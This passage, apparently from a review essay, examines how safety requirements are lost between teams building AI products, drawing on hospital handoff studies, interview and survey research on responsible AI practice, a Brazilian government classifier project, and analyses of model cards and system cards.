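Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, far above the rest. Without those two, the combined rate falls from 17.3 to 15.1, a drop of 13% rather than 23%. The two hospitals may have had the most to gain from better handoffs, or they may have started in an unusually bad six months and would have improved anyway.

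Later studies consistently found that I-PASS improves what doctors tell each other, but their findings differ on whether patients benefit. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handoffs that included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and doctors in training reported 47% fewer harmful events caused by poor handoffs. But this was another before-and-after comparison, and the doctors who reported the events had themselves taken the training. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that teaches I-PASS, though they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

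In a less encouraging randomised trial, six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS in random order in 2018 and 2019. Their handoffs improved, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The trial was small, and its margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise in preventable harm. Intensive care units also watch their patients closely, so they may catch many mistakes from poor handoffs that would be missed elsewhere. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) likewise found better handoffs for 18 months after training, but no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions.

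People can also lose the habit of following a handoff method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's department where doctors had stopped following much of the method. After the department added a new handoff tool called CORES, the doctors included 47% of the required parts, and retraining raised this to 67%. After the retraining, they gave contingency plans in 93% of handoffs but stated how ill the patient was in only 13%, the same as before.

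Doctors changing shift have advantages that AI companies lack. They share a profession and a goal, repeat the same kind of handoff every day, and may learn within hours if something went wrong. An engineer and a hospital's buyer have few of these advantages and may never speak. I-PASS is therefore most useful as evidence about handoffs between people who already want the same thing, such as two safety engineers, and does not address conflicts of interest.

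The receiver's synthesis still seems worth trying at a sale. In the hospital example, the buyer would have to tell the vendor in their own words what the hospital was getting: "It catches 95% of urgent messages, whatever language they're in, and we don't need anyone to read them at night." An engineer who heard this could correct both mistakes. But Starmer and colleagues tested the training, the feedback and the five-part format together, so we can't tell from their results how much repeating the information back achieves by itself.

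### Getting people to act on what they receive

A requirement can reach someone intact and still not change what they would do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem, and told some participants to consider the code first. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the team's university, that the researchers could find no effect on the answers.

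That does not rule out a small effect, and people may act differently at work than they say they would in a scenario. A code of ethics is also much more general than a safety requirement. Telling an engineer to avoid harm does not tell them that nobody reads the hospital's inbox at night, so the experiment is better evidence about company principles than about a specific condition in a product brief.

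McNamara and colleagues found a hint that news stories might work better. Participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested stories directly, after fieldwork at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) processes. The researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings, working sessions and interviews during 2023. The organisation's governance team had written templates and training materials and was coaching staff to use them. One data scientist filled in a template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team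 completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

These staff had received the instructions and help in following them, but they did not work out which harms their own product might cause, so they had no specific safety requirement to pass on. Clearer templates would probably not have helped much. The study covers a single organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings, but of these studies, it gives the closest view of work inside an AI project.

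Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write what they call sticky stories: short, concrete accounts of surprising and severe harm from the kind of system the reader is building. In one, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and the lift eventually traps him for hours. The team recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI, and asked them to list possible harms from their own projects. Everyone did a first task without stories. For a second, on a different fairness goal, the team randomly gave each person either sticky stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

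| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, then the second | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task, then the second | 1.5, then 1.3 | 1.3, then 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the change within each group. The comparison between the two kinds of story does not have this problem, but its measures still favor the sticky stories. Time on the task includes time spent reading them, and one participant asked for extra stories and spent 31 minutes on five. The system that wrote the stories was also designed to cover varied harms and overlooked groups, so participants may have taken some of the new categories directly from the stories.

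One participant working on code generation first said that the field had very little potential to harm society, and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the sticky stories, the participant called one implausible but accepted that a model could work worse for code written by people who do not use English. That is close to the assumption that failed in the invented hospital, and no one had told the participant to look for it.

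Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether the harms people listed were likely, or whether their products became safer. Vivid stories could draw attention to dramatic failures and away from dull ones, such as an inbox that nobody is assigned to check at night. Two months later the team wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, but people who had changed something may have been more willing to reply. The session also took place outside the participants' normal work, with a researcher present and no deadline. If Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is right, the extra effort will fade once people return to jobs that reward them for something else, but one session with so few follow-up replies is not enough evidence to tell whether it does.

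## What engineers and product managers say happens

Most of the evidence about how safety requirements are passed on inside AI companies comes from asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people in industry who build AI products or work on responsible AI. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and two used controlled experiments.

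### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews can reveal unstated requirements and places where the two sides of a handoff understood the same words differently. People's beliefs about their responsibilities matter even when wrong, because they influence what people check and pass on.

Self-reports are much weaker evidence of how often requirements get lost, or why. People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. They may forget the handoffs that went smoothly, and few will say that they lost a requirement themselves. An engineer may blame a vague brief while the product manager who wrote it remembers explaining everything in a meeting.

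Adding up the studies does not solve this problem. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers, about three-quarters, mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other development. The share of companies that do this could be quite different, because a paper counts once whether two of its interviewees complained or all of them did.

Changes over time are also hard to judge, because the earlier and later studies mostly recruited different people. In studies published before 2023, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Participants in later studies usually had, and more of them described specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and standard documentation. One study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they too thought that people had begun to take AI ethics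 more seriously.

Being aware of a problem does not give people the skill to address it. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The project's records would show that the team had tested for fairness, even though the tests no longer had much to do with the harm they were meant to prevent.

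Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that classify or predict. Deng and colleagues call for more research on product managers, procurement staff, generative AI, and frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can therefore use what engineers elsewhere say to identify what might go wrong at a frontier company, but not to estimate how often it does.

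### What reaches the engineers

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is the closest look at the handoff between product and model teams. It draws on interviews with 45 people in 28 organisations, six of them big technology companies. In 13 of the organisations, data scientists built a model first and colleagues then designed a product around it. In another 13, the product came first and its team asked for a model to support it. The remaining two developed both in parallel.

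When a project started with the model, the model's builders might receive only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. Starting with the product did not reliably help, because product teams often failed to turn their requirements into clear requirements for the model. One model team never learned where its model was meant to be used, so it could not decide which data to include. The makers of the hospital assistant could have had the same difficulty deciding which languages to test.

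The requirements that reached model teams were mostly about accuracy, privacy and data security. Only two participants from model teams had received a fairness requirement, and nine people said fairness was not a concern for them yet. Those numbers are probably out of date, since Deng and colleagues report that fairness testing has become more common, but the difference between privacy and fairness still needs explaining.

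Privacy and security requirements may have lasted because somebody outside the team could enforce them. They typically came from the law or from the owner of the data, who would have noticed if the team ignored them. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank responsible AI concerns. Privacy came first in all four, and they connect this with the influence of privacy regulation. But privacy may also be easier than fairness to turn into instructions, such as "remove the names". To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find a vague requirement that is strongly enforced, or a clear one that nobody enforces.

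In studies of regulated industries, including finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. This resembles the decoupling of policy from practice, and it suggests that legal pressure can keep a requirement on paper without ensuring that the work gets done.

Model teams were poorly informed about the setting in which people would use the model. Eight of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed described models that did well on the data the team had received but worked less well in real use, because the real data were different. The teams knew too little about the real data to check for this in advance. One participant had received a 50-row spreadsheet to build a model from. Another complained of having "no say" in what data the product team chose.

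Often somebody in the organisation understood the data but had never written the details down. Model teams then had to find that person and get some of their time, which was difficult if the person worked in another department or company. One data scientist wished for a week or two with a single colleague who could explain the data. Without constant contact, the data scientist said, "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it", which means that nobody notices a domain assumption is wrong.

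Labelling can change a requirement too. One participant sent the same specification to several labelling companies, and they disagreed widely about which labels to apply. If the makers of the hospital assistant had hired labellers to mark urgent messages, those labellers would in effect have decided what "urgent" meant. A recall of 95% would then show only that the assistant identified 95% of the messages the labellers had marked urgent, and a nurse might have marked different ones.

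During handoffs, people sometimes add promises that nobody can keep. One project manager wanted to claim that a product would produce no false positives, and a member of the model team had to explain that this would not work. Nahar and colleagues recommend involving data scientists while the product's requirements are still open. The two organisations that developed the product and the model in parallel reported fewer problems, and one participant credited this to involving data scientists early, when they could reject unrealistic requirements. This sample is too small to show that parallel development caused the improvement.

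These accounts come mainly from one side. Of the 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and only five were managers, and the researchers spoke to no clients. In several organisations they could interview only one person. Ten participants commented on a draft of the paper and generally agreed with it, but we do not know whether their product managers would have.

Other studies also include people who don't build the models, and some of the complaints in them are about the interviewees' own abilities. Deng and colleagues cite five interview studies in which many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain the company's goals for AI in a form that developers could implement. Technical staff often had no training in explaining the results of a fairness test to designers or managers. Both groups seem to find it hard to explain things in terms the other can use,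 which makes it less likely that the model builders are simply blaming others.

### Companies that already have safety experts

Hiring safety specialists may not fully solve these problems for an AI company. Makers of cars and medical equipment have employed such specialists for decades and must follow detailed safety standards, yet their staff describe some of the same difficulties.

For *Communication channels in safety analysis* (2018), Wang, Graziotin and colleagues surveyed 39 people and interviewed another 21 at seven companies, five of them in the car industry. Wang also spent three weeks observing one company's safety department. The study covered safety analysis, in which experts look for possible causes of accidents and derive safety requirements to prevent them.

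Interviewees complained that the information was fragmented. Authors uploaded their own files to a server, where nobody reviewed or maintained them. A colleague who found a file might not understand it or know whether it was current. One expert thought scattered information could be worse than missing information. The expert said that having 90% of the facts is sometimes enough to solve a problem, but called it "serious" when a complete safety case is spread over several tools.

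The information was also inconsistent. Some staff first recorded the results of a safety analysis in ordinary documents and updated the official requirements only at set times. Between updates, a developer who consulted the official version could build to a requirement that the safety expert had already changed, even though both had followed the procedure.

Safety experts and developers misunderstood each other most when the product was new. One interviewee said there was "no problem" with electronic control units, an established product. But experts whose experience came from those units did not know enough about a new kind of control unit to understand its development in detail. AI companies may be more exposed to this problem, because their products change faster than cars do and a safety specialist's experience can be out of date within a year or so.

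Sales and purchasing staff were even further removed from safety work. One interviewee doubted that these departments "could help us a lot on developing a safe product". The interviewee's department had once had to teach them general safety knowledge, but could not tell whether the lessons had worked and thought the learners seemed unwilling. Another employee did not want to spend much time on safety analysis because it was "not my main job". If the engineers in the hospital example had taken the same view, they would have seen no reason to check the sales brochure, where recall was misreported as accuracy.

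Wang and colleagues' evidence is better for identifying kinds of failure than for ranking them, because they list ten main challenges but do not report how many people raised each one. Of the 60 participants, 51 worked for one group of companies. Only one participant worked in sales and one in purchasing. A company representative distributed the survey, which may have discouraged criticism.

A separate study by Martins and Gorschek found that safety experts and the people who write requirements may not work together. They interviewed 19 practitioners at 11 companies that make safety-critical systems, and none of the companies regularly included requirements engineers in its safety teams. *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems* (Madugalla, Dong and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study and adds that practitioners saw requirements documents mainly as a way to demonstrate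 compliance and did not rely on them to communicate with each other.

They also report that 61% of the companies managed requirements using only word processors and spreadsheets. That figure cannot be exact for 11 companies, since six would be 55% and seven would be 64%, but probably more than half did. With such tools, finding every design decision and test that depends on a changed requirement takes a lot of manual work.

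Researchers have paid little attention to this division. Martins and Gorschek also reviewed 151 studies of requirements in safety-critical systems, and Madugalla and colleagues report that only 11 of these, about 7%, proposed a method that properly combined safety analysis with requirements engineering. Only three explicitly tried to improve communication among everyone involved in a system's life. An AI company that creates a safety team therefore has no well-tested way to connect that team with the people who write the product's requirements.

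### Building on someone else's model

Developers who build on an existing model have a further problem because another company made many of the decisions that affect safety. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 16 such developers and a survey of another 86, and compares the answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Most of the developers worked on ordinary software, and only two of the 16 interviewed worked on safety-critical systems.

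When the interviewers asked an open question about "AI safety", the developers described faults they might find in their own products, such as invented facts, offensive replies, leaks of private data and users tricking a model into ignoring its rules. For one developer, safety meant that answers should not break local laws or offend people.

This translation is useful because an engineer can test for an offensive reply but not for a lack of "AI safety" in general. It also narrows the subject, and the interviewers contributed to this by steering interviewees back to technical faults when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. The study therefore can't show that developers ignore wider harms. But the answers that Gao and colleagues print come from the start of the interviews, so steering is unlikely to explain them.

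The developers' practices were similarly narrow. Fourteen of the 16 described testing their models for failures, and 11 repeatedly improving a model or system to prevent them. Only five described studying a model's background for risks, and three described working out who the software's users would be and what might harm or offend them. Others may have done these things without mentioning them. Still, a developer who does not ask about the users cannot list the domain assumptions, and later tests will probably miss the same things.

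Comparing the survey with real incidents gives some support to this worry. On average, respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use of the software the least important of eight concerns, yet it featured in 31% of the incidents. They rated problems in the data used to adapt a model most important, but these featured in only 8%. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse.

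The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Developers rated both concerns as very important, at 4.21 and 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. The incident database also relies on what the public can see. If bad training data leads a model to give a biased answer, a news report will describe the answer but may not mention the data. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that many harms depend on how people use a product, so testing the model alone will not reveal them.

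Half of the 16 developers relied on outside companies to follow practices that prevent failures. This is often sensible, because software teams have long divided systems into modules so that each team can work without knowing the details of everyone else's, and few small businesses could check a large model's training data even if they had access to it. But this way of working also lets each developer assume that a danger is the responsibility of whoever made the previous component or will use the next one.

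Each company may lack information it needs to deal with the danger alone. Deng and colleagues explain that the maker of a general-purpose model may have no access to data about the people who use a customer's product, while the customer may know little about the decisions that went into the model. The customer may also hold the sensitive data that the maker needs to check for bias. They cite interview research that uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit to what a company can see of decisions made elsewhere in the chain.

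This can happen even within a group of companies. Some of the subsidiaries that Wang and colleagues studied inherited functions from their parent company, which kept the detailed design documents. The subsidiaries could analyse their own additions but could not fully assess how these would interact with the inherited functions. A business that builds a medical assistant on a frontier model is in much the same position.

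This evidence applies quite directly to frontier companies, because downstream developers are their customers. It suggests that a frontier company should not assume its customers have read its warnings, worked out who the users will be or tested for misuse. It is much less informative about how the company's own staff pass requirements to each other.

### What product managers say

In the hospital example, the product manager is the first person to rewrite the safety officer's concern. In earlier studies, researchers mainly interviewed engineers and ethics specialists, who described product managers from the outside. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves about using generative AI responsibly. They interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and ran an online survey of 303 people in product-related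 jobs in several countries.

Only 49% of the survey's respondents described themselves as product managers. The rest worked in product marketing, design, engineering and other roles. Google funded the research. A large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation among its employees and partners, who were assured that the company would not see the data.

The interviewees described three main obstacles. They did not know what responsible use required, they thought another team was handling it, or their employer rewarded them for something else. One said that people did not know what to test or how an AI product might harm anyone. A product manager in that position does not yet have a specific safety requirement to pass on.

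Another interviewee described the many teams and approvals a product went through before launch, and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". That trust is reasonable if one of those colleagues has checked the product, but if they all reason the same way, it can pass through every team without anyone examining the risk.

The complaints about rewards fit the economic theory that people do less unmeasured work when their other work is measured. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and another said that everyone watches targets for growth and speed. Deng and colleagues describe some recent studies in which a reward may have helped. Companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, and this motivated people to keep producing it despite the effort.

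Of the 303 people surveyed, 76.57% said that they or their team lacked clarity on what "responsibility" looks like, 46.20% lacked resources or tools, and 36.96% lacked incentives. Confusion appears to be by far the most common obstacle, but the answers are inconsistent. The 232 people who reported a lack of clarity and the 83 (27.39%) who ticked "None" in answer to the same question add up to 315, so at least 12 people must have said both that they lacked clarity and that they faced no challenges.

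If the overlap is only from people ticking contradictory boxes, as sometimes happens in online surveys, the result hardly changes. Removing 12 people from the 232 leaves 220, or 73% of the sample. But the paper does not explain the overlap, and an error in the table could be larger. The next most common challenge is 30 percentage points lower, so the original answers would be worth checking before relying on the 76.57%.

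The figure concerns what responsible behaviour looks like, not whose job it is. Only 17.16% ticked a separate option about unclear expectations or relevance to their role. The evidence that product managers leave the matter to other teams therefore comes from the interviews. The survey could easily have missed this, because someone who wrongly believes another team is handling a risk will not feel confused about it.

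Smith and colleagues also asked what people did when they used generative AI:

| Action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited the AI tools | 25.4% |
| Did adversarial testing | 14.2% |
| Took no action | 19.8% |

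Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The survey covered every use of generative AI at work, including writing emails and summarising meetings, so its 86% figure is not the share of AI products that go without such testing. Someone using a chatbot to draft an advertisement has much less reason to test it this way than someone about to release a medical assistant, and the published figures do not separate these groups.

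Privacy again comes first. Smith and colleagues point out that a product manager can protect data without a budget or permission, whereas an audit or a programme of adversarial testing needs specialists, time and support from other teams. Privacy requirements may therefore survive partly because they take few resources to meet, as well as because they are clear and backed by law.

### "Fourteen times more likely"

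Smith and colleagues report an odds ratio of 14.44 for the link between having a company policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. This is the source of their claim that leadership commitment and company principles make some responsible practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but the highest odds ratios are 7.06 for principles and 4.42 for leadership commitment.

An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

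odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 14.44 means that the odds for people with a policy are 14.44 times as high:

0.053 × 14.44 ≈ 0.76

To turn these odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

0.76 / 1.76 ≈ 0.43

So 43% of people with a policy would do adversarial testing, 8.6 times the starting figure of 5%. If the starting figure were 20%, the same odds ratio would give 78%, just under four times as many. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when the event is rare in both groups.

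The 5% is an assumption, since the paper does not report how many people without a policy did such testing. It is plausible because, if about a quarter of the respondents had a policy, rates of 43% and 5% would produce roughly the 14.2% in the table. The association is large even with this correction. But only 43 people in the survey reported adversarial testing, so the estimate could be far off, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

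Even if the ratio were correct, it would not show that writing a policy leads people to test. Companies that sell AI products have more reason than others both to write a policy and to test. Smith and colleagues adjusted for company size and industry, but two companies of the same size in the same industry can use AI very differently. Testing may also lead to policies, if alarming results persuade managers to write one. The researchers also relied on respondents to report both policies and testing, and people who do adversarial testing are probably more likely to know that their company has a policy.

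A company could get better evidence by introducing a policy to its teams in random order and recording how much each team tested before and after. The Argentine hospitals did something similar with their handoff method. Until somebody tries this, the survey is better evidence that policies and testing tend to occur together than that one causes the other.

### Who thinks they can stop a release

In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as gatekeepers who could decide whether a product goes ahead. Engineers in one of those studies saw them as the people to convince before anyone could act on an ethical concern. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed instead saw their job as upholding standards that senior managers had set, and they expected those managers to make the important ethical decisions. Smith and colleagues call this role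 a guardrail.

Both descriptions can be accurate. An engineer may see only that the product manager refused to delay a launch, while the product manager knows that a director had already fixed the date. But interviews are a poor way to find out who has the power to decide, because each group has an interest in saying that someone else has it. If engineers wait for product managers to decide, and product managers wait for their own managers, a concern can go unanswered even though everyone agrees it is serious. Smith and colleagues ask where this chain of waiting ends, but they did not follow a decision up to the top.

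A safety officer might persuade a gatekeeper with a good argument about patients who write at night, but a guardrail needs a rule from above, such as one that bars any medical product from sale until the customer has named someone to read its alerts. One interviewee suggested that support from leaders also makes it easier to raise a problem that no rule covers, since it "frees everyone else" to say what worries them.

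Another interviewee described a tool that helps product managers uphold such rules. They use it to record each request for data, along with the data's licence and how it was collected. After approval, a reference number goes into the product's record, where security or compliance staff can look it up later. The tool provides traceability, and product managers have a reason to keep its records accurate because auditors may read them. In the hospital example, someone reading such a record might have noticed that all the test messages were in English. The record would not have revealed the unread inbox unless somebody had already thought to add a field for it.

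## What project records keep and leave out

People write tickets, scripts and meeting notes during a project, before they know how it will turn out. These documents can show what a team had recorded by a given date, but a researcher has to decide which sentences count as requirements.

### A text classifier in Brazil

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) uses documents and interviews to follow one project from January 2025 to March 2026. Citizens had submitted more than 60,000 policy proposals through a national website run by Brazil's government. This was too many for officials to read by hand, so a publicly funded team built a machine-learning model to sort them by theme.

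The team never wrote a requirements specification, so the researchers reconstructed one. They gathered all 43 documents they could find for the classifier: 10 tickets, 15 records of code changes, 6 programming notebooks, 5 presentations and 7 sets of meeting notes. They counted as a requirement any condition the classifier had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, even if nobody had labelled it as one. They merged conditions that meant the same thing, so notes about "saving", "publishing" and "loading" the model became one requirement. Finally, they interviewed six people from the project and the government to confirm or correct the reconstructed history.

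This produced 95 requirements and criteria. Ferreira and colleagues call an item formalised if a ticket or meeting note states it explicitly.

| Kind of item | What it covers | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | What the classifier should do | 13 of 21 |
| Non-functional requirements | How well it should do it, and within what limits | 6 of 12 |
| Acceptance criteria | When someone accepts a piece of work | 13 of 23 |
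| Evaluation criteria | How the team assesses the classifier | 6 of 22 |
| Success criteria | What would make the project worthwhile | 0 of 17 |
| Total | | 38 of 95 (40%) |

The team recorded what to build much more often than why it was worth building. If the makers of the hospital assistant kept similar records, a ticket would probably mention the escalation feature but not the patient who might die waiting. One reason may be that a ticket assigns a specific task, and a goal like "help officials answer citizens" can't be marked as done. About two-thirds of the 95 items first appeared in the two phases when the team organized its work around tickets.

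The 40% figure depends on how the researchers classified and counted the items. They call the other 57 tacit, but they found traces of them in code, slides and other documents, so a patient reader could have recovered them. On the other hand, the interviews revealed 21 requirements and criteria that were not among the 95. With those included, the team had formalised 38 of 116, or 33%.

### The list of themes

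The most important requirement was the list of themes, and nobody had clear authority over it. At first the team used an algorithm that grouped similar proposals without a list. Officials found the groups hard to use, and a dictionary of categories passed between the AI team, the moderators and the government body that had requested the platform. When the dictionary seemed almost finished, someone rejected it as "not at all what I want, from a business point of view".

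The team then asked for an existing vocabulary and settled on one that federal agencies already used. Interviewees from the government and from the project each said their own side had suggested it. The government body's director considered it the best one available at the time, but not a good one.

The team first used the official terms to guide the algorithm's grouping, then as the standard for judging the groups it produced. The terms were later part of the reason the team switched to a model that learns from labelled examples. A list chosen largely because it was available and official had come to define the system's task, and no requirements document recorded the change.

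There was no agreed list of requirements before the handoff, so this was mostly not a handoff loss. People found out what they wanted by rejecting what they saw. But interviewees on both sides did have one condition, that ordinary citizens should understand the themes, and the director criticised the official vocabulary as "the language of the administration". The team never formalised the requirements about vocabulary, so someone who read only the tickets and meeting notes could easily miss the disagreement.

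### The missing processors

The second episode looks more like a handoff loss. The government preferred a small in-house model to a commercial product, so the project needed computers that could run the model. The team developed it on laboratory machines with graphics processors. Early project records included limits on the computing environment, but nobody turned those limits into formal requirements.

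The team had to integrate the model with servers run by a state-owned company. The servers had no graphics processors, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. The team also lacked credentials for the production database where it had to write the results of sorting existing proposals. The product required three categories with a score for each, but the model supplied one category with three scores. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the final classifier ever reached production.

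The hosting company presumably knew what its servers contained, but, as with the hospital's night inbox, someone had to tell the people building the system. Six of the seven environmental constraints in the project's documents came from a single late ticket about the production database.

### Who wrote the requirements down

Technical staff, rather than the government body, the product team or the moderators, were the first to record each of the 33 functional and non-functional requirements. Ferreira and colleagues caution that this does not show that the engineers invented the requirements, because the person who records an idea may not have thought of it and the collection contained no government-side documents. The presentations and meeting notes came from the researchers' own files, so some of the product team's writing may also be missing.

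The lead researcher had worked on the AI team as an engineer since January 2025. This gave the study unusual access, but the researcher was also interviewing their own colleagues and analysing decisions they had taken part in. A second researcher reviewed the coding of the interviews, but the lead researcher analysed the documents alone.

The study covers one public project, and a proposal filed under the wrong theme is unlikely to injure anyone. It doesn't show whether staff record a condition more carefully when they know that a life may depend on it. The researchers found no substantive discussion of whether the classifier worked worse for some groups of citizens, but they had not asked about it. Frontier AI companies have safety staff and written policies, so they may formalise more requirements. But requirements seem just as likely to surface there through disappointing outputs and late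 integration, as they did in Brazil.

### What model cards and system cards pass on

Outsiders can rarely read a frontier company's tickets and meeting notes, but they can read its model cards and system cards. Developers also publish datasheets, which describe datasets, and some vendors give buyers FactSheets about an AI service. A downstream developer may have little other information.

Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined ten model cards and ten datasheets sentence by sentence. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% in the datasheets were relevant to requirements. Their definition of relevance was broad, covering any statement about the model's or dataset's purpose, abilities, performance or limits. They also deliberately looked for high-quality examples, so these figures don't represent typical model cards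 or datasheets.

They then tried to rewrite the sentences using three standard templates for requirements. Two of the templates could not easily express a known limitation. For example, the card for Meta's Llama 2 model disclosed that testing had covered only English. Rewriting this as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" would turn a fact into a goal. In Zave and Jackson's terms, these two templates have a place for the requirement and the specification but not for K, the domain assumptions. The third template, Volere, has a category for such facts, "external factors", which made up 27% to 77% of the relevant sentences in each model card.

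Even a careful engineer who copies a supplier's model card into one of the other two templates could therefore leave out the fact that matters most to the hospital.

Ordinary model cards contain less detail. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable-use policy. Safety sections often gave a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested for harm or when the safeguards failed.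 More popular models did not have fuller documentation, so demand from users does not seem to be improving it.

The system cards of frontier companies are much longer, but uneven. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, reconstructs requirements from the card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators picked out statements about what the model could do or which threats OpenAI had reduced. They and a third expert agreed on 74 such claims, then inferred the requirement each was meant to satisfy. This produced 22 requirements, which the card had not set out as a list.

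Of the 74 claims, 29 supported a single requirement, about limiting the model's chemical and biological capabilities. The card did not define fairness and supported it with one claim, a result on a bias benchmark called BBQ. On emotional dependence, the card described plans for further research but no testable behaviour.

The number of claims is a poor measure of how seriously OpenAI took each risk, since the risk of a biological weapon, which could kill many people, may take more tests to rule out. A bigger problem is that nine of the 22 requirements are worded as comparisons with earlier models, such as requiring fewer hallucinations, so GPT-5 could meet them and still be too unreliable for a hospital.

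But this wording comes from Khuu and colleagues, not from OpenAI. One of their requirements is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potential danger, so it almost certainly did not intend this as a safety requirement. Reconstructing requirements from a published card is therefore risky, and Khuu and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who write the cards.

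Even an accurate system card may cover only the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most leave out surrounding components, such as access controls and logging, although these can affect the risk more than the model does.

### What a trace would have to record

Traceability would remove this guesswork by letting anyone follow a test result back to the harm the test was meant to prevent. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's software projects, requires links in both directions between software requirements and the higher-level requirements they came from. It also requires links from the software requirements to hazards, design, tests and known failures to meet a requirement, and from the design to the code. For one lower class of software, NASA drops the links to design and code but keeps those to hazards, tests and failures.

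An AI product needs a few more links. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds data requirements, test sets, scoring rules and thresholds, with a record of each version. Without the test set's version, nobody can tell what "95% recall" referred to. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) describes a template that links each data requirement to a goal for the whole system, so readers can see why the data matter.

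For the invented hospital, the record could fit on one page:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Clinical safety officer: a delayed reply could kill a patient |
| Requirement | Staff see at least 95% of urgent messages in time to act |
| Assumption 1 | Patients' messages resemble the test set. Confirmed by: nobody yet |
| Assumption 2 | Someone reads the inbox at all hours. Confirmed by: nobody yet |
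| Specification and test | 95% recall on version 3 of the test set, English only |
| Release decision | Name of the person who approved it, and which assumptions were still unconfirmed |
| Reasons to check again | New model version, new patient languages, new night rota |

The words "nobody yet" would be the most useful part of this record, because they show the hospital's buyer what to ask about. The row for the release decision would also show whether a requirement was forgotten or overruled.

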